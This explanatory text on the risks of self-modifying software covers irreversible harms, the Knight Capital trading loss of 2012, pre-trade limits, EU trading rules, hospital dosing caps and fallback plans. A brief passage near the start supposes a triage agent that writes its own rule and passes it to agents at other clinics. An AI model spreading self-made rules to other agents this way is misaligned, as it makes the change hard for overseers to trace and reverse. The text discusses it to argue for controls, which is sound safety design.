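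Rolling back a change affects only what the system does next. It cannot undo a treatment or a three-week delay in treating a patient's heart disease. A trading firm generally cannot cancel a completed trade, so it has to make the opposite trade at the market price at that time. A bank can reopen a refused loan application, but the applicant may have already lost the house she wanted to buy.

Shared memory also makes a change harder to reverse. If the triage agent had sent its rule to agents at five other clinics, deleting the original would leave five copies. Those agents might also have written new rules based on it. The developer would need a record of where each note went and what other agents derived from it, or might have to restore all six agents.

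### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Faulty software cost Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The software acted much faster than its operators could. People made the change that caused the loss, so this was not self-modification. The firm's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in an October 2013 order.

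Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight no longer used. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned it on.

| Date or time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves it in the program |
| 2005 | Knight moves the code that counts completed trades and does not retest Power Peg |
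| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs the new code in stages, but a technician misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sends staff 97 emails that mention a Power Peg error; nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without counting the shares already traded |
| Over the next 45 minutes | The program turns 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks |

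Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, meaning it had sold borrowed shares that it would have to buy back later. It lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to reverse the change. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the reused switch then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Staff had not checked how the older version would handle that day's orders, which is why a rollback needs testing before release.

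Knight missed a chance to act on the emails, which began almost an hour and a half before the market opened. It had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. A monitoring system needs someone who is responsible for each warning and has the authority to stop the software.

### Limits and a safe fallback

Even an alert operator would have been too slow once trading began. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

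A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the market. US rules already required brokers like Knight to have controls to block orders that exceeded preset capital limits or appeared to be mistakes. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and imposed a $12 million penalty.

The EU's algorithmic trading rules require firms to limit the price, value and number of their orders. Firms must also be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. This last control suits self-modifying software because it works without anyone having to recognise what has gone wrong.

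A hospital could use similar limits. For example, doctors could set a maximum insulin dose for each patient that the dosing software cannot exceed. The limit must be in a separate program that the dosing software cannot edit.

Limits of this kind catch only extreme actions. A credit agent that unfairly refused one applicant in ten might never trigger one. The bank could also limit how many people a new version affects before results arrive. If a version handles n cases a day and outcomes take d days, then about this many people will pass through it before the bank sees the first result:

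N = n × d

If the new version handles 100 applicants a day and each result takes 30 days, N is 3,000. If it handles only five a day and the old version handles the rest, N falls to 150. But the bank would then collect evidence 20 times more slowly, so it would have to keep the new version unchanged for longer.

When a limit or alarm stops the system, something else has to take over. A trading firm can usually stop sending orders, although it still has to manage the positions it already holds. A hospital that switches off its sepsis alert may leave patients less safe. Article 15(4) of the AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to keep a system resilient, but the right plan depends on what the system does.

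A locked earlier version is often the best fallback if staff test it regularly on current cases. Otherwise, the hospital needs enough skilled people to do the work themselves. If software renews 1,000 prescriptions a day and doctors can review only 200, switching it off leaves 800 renewals waiting each day. The hospital should decide in advance which patients come first, and practise working without the software while it is still running properly.
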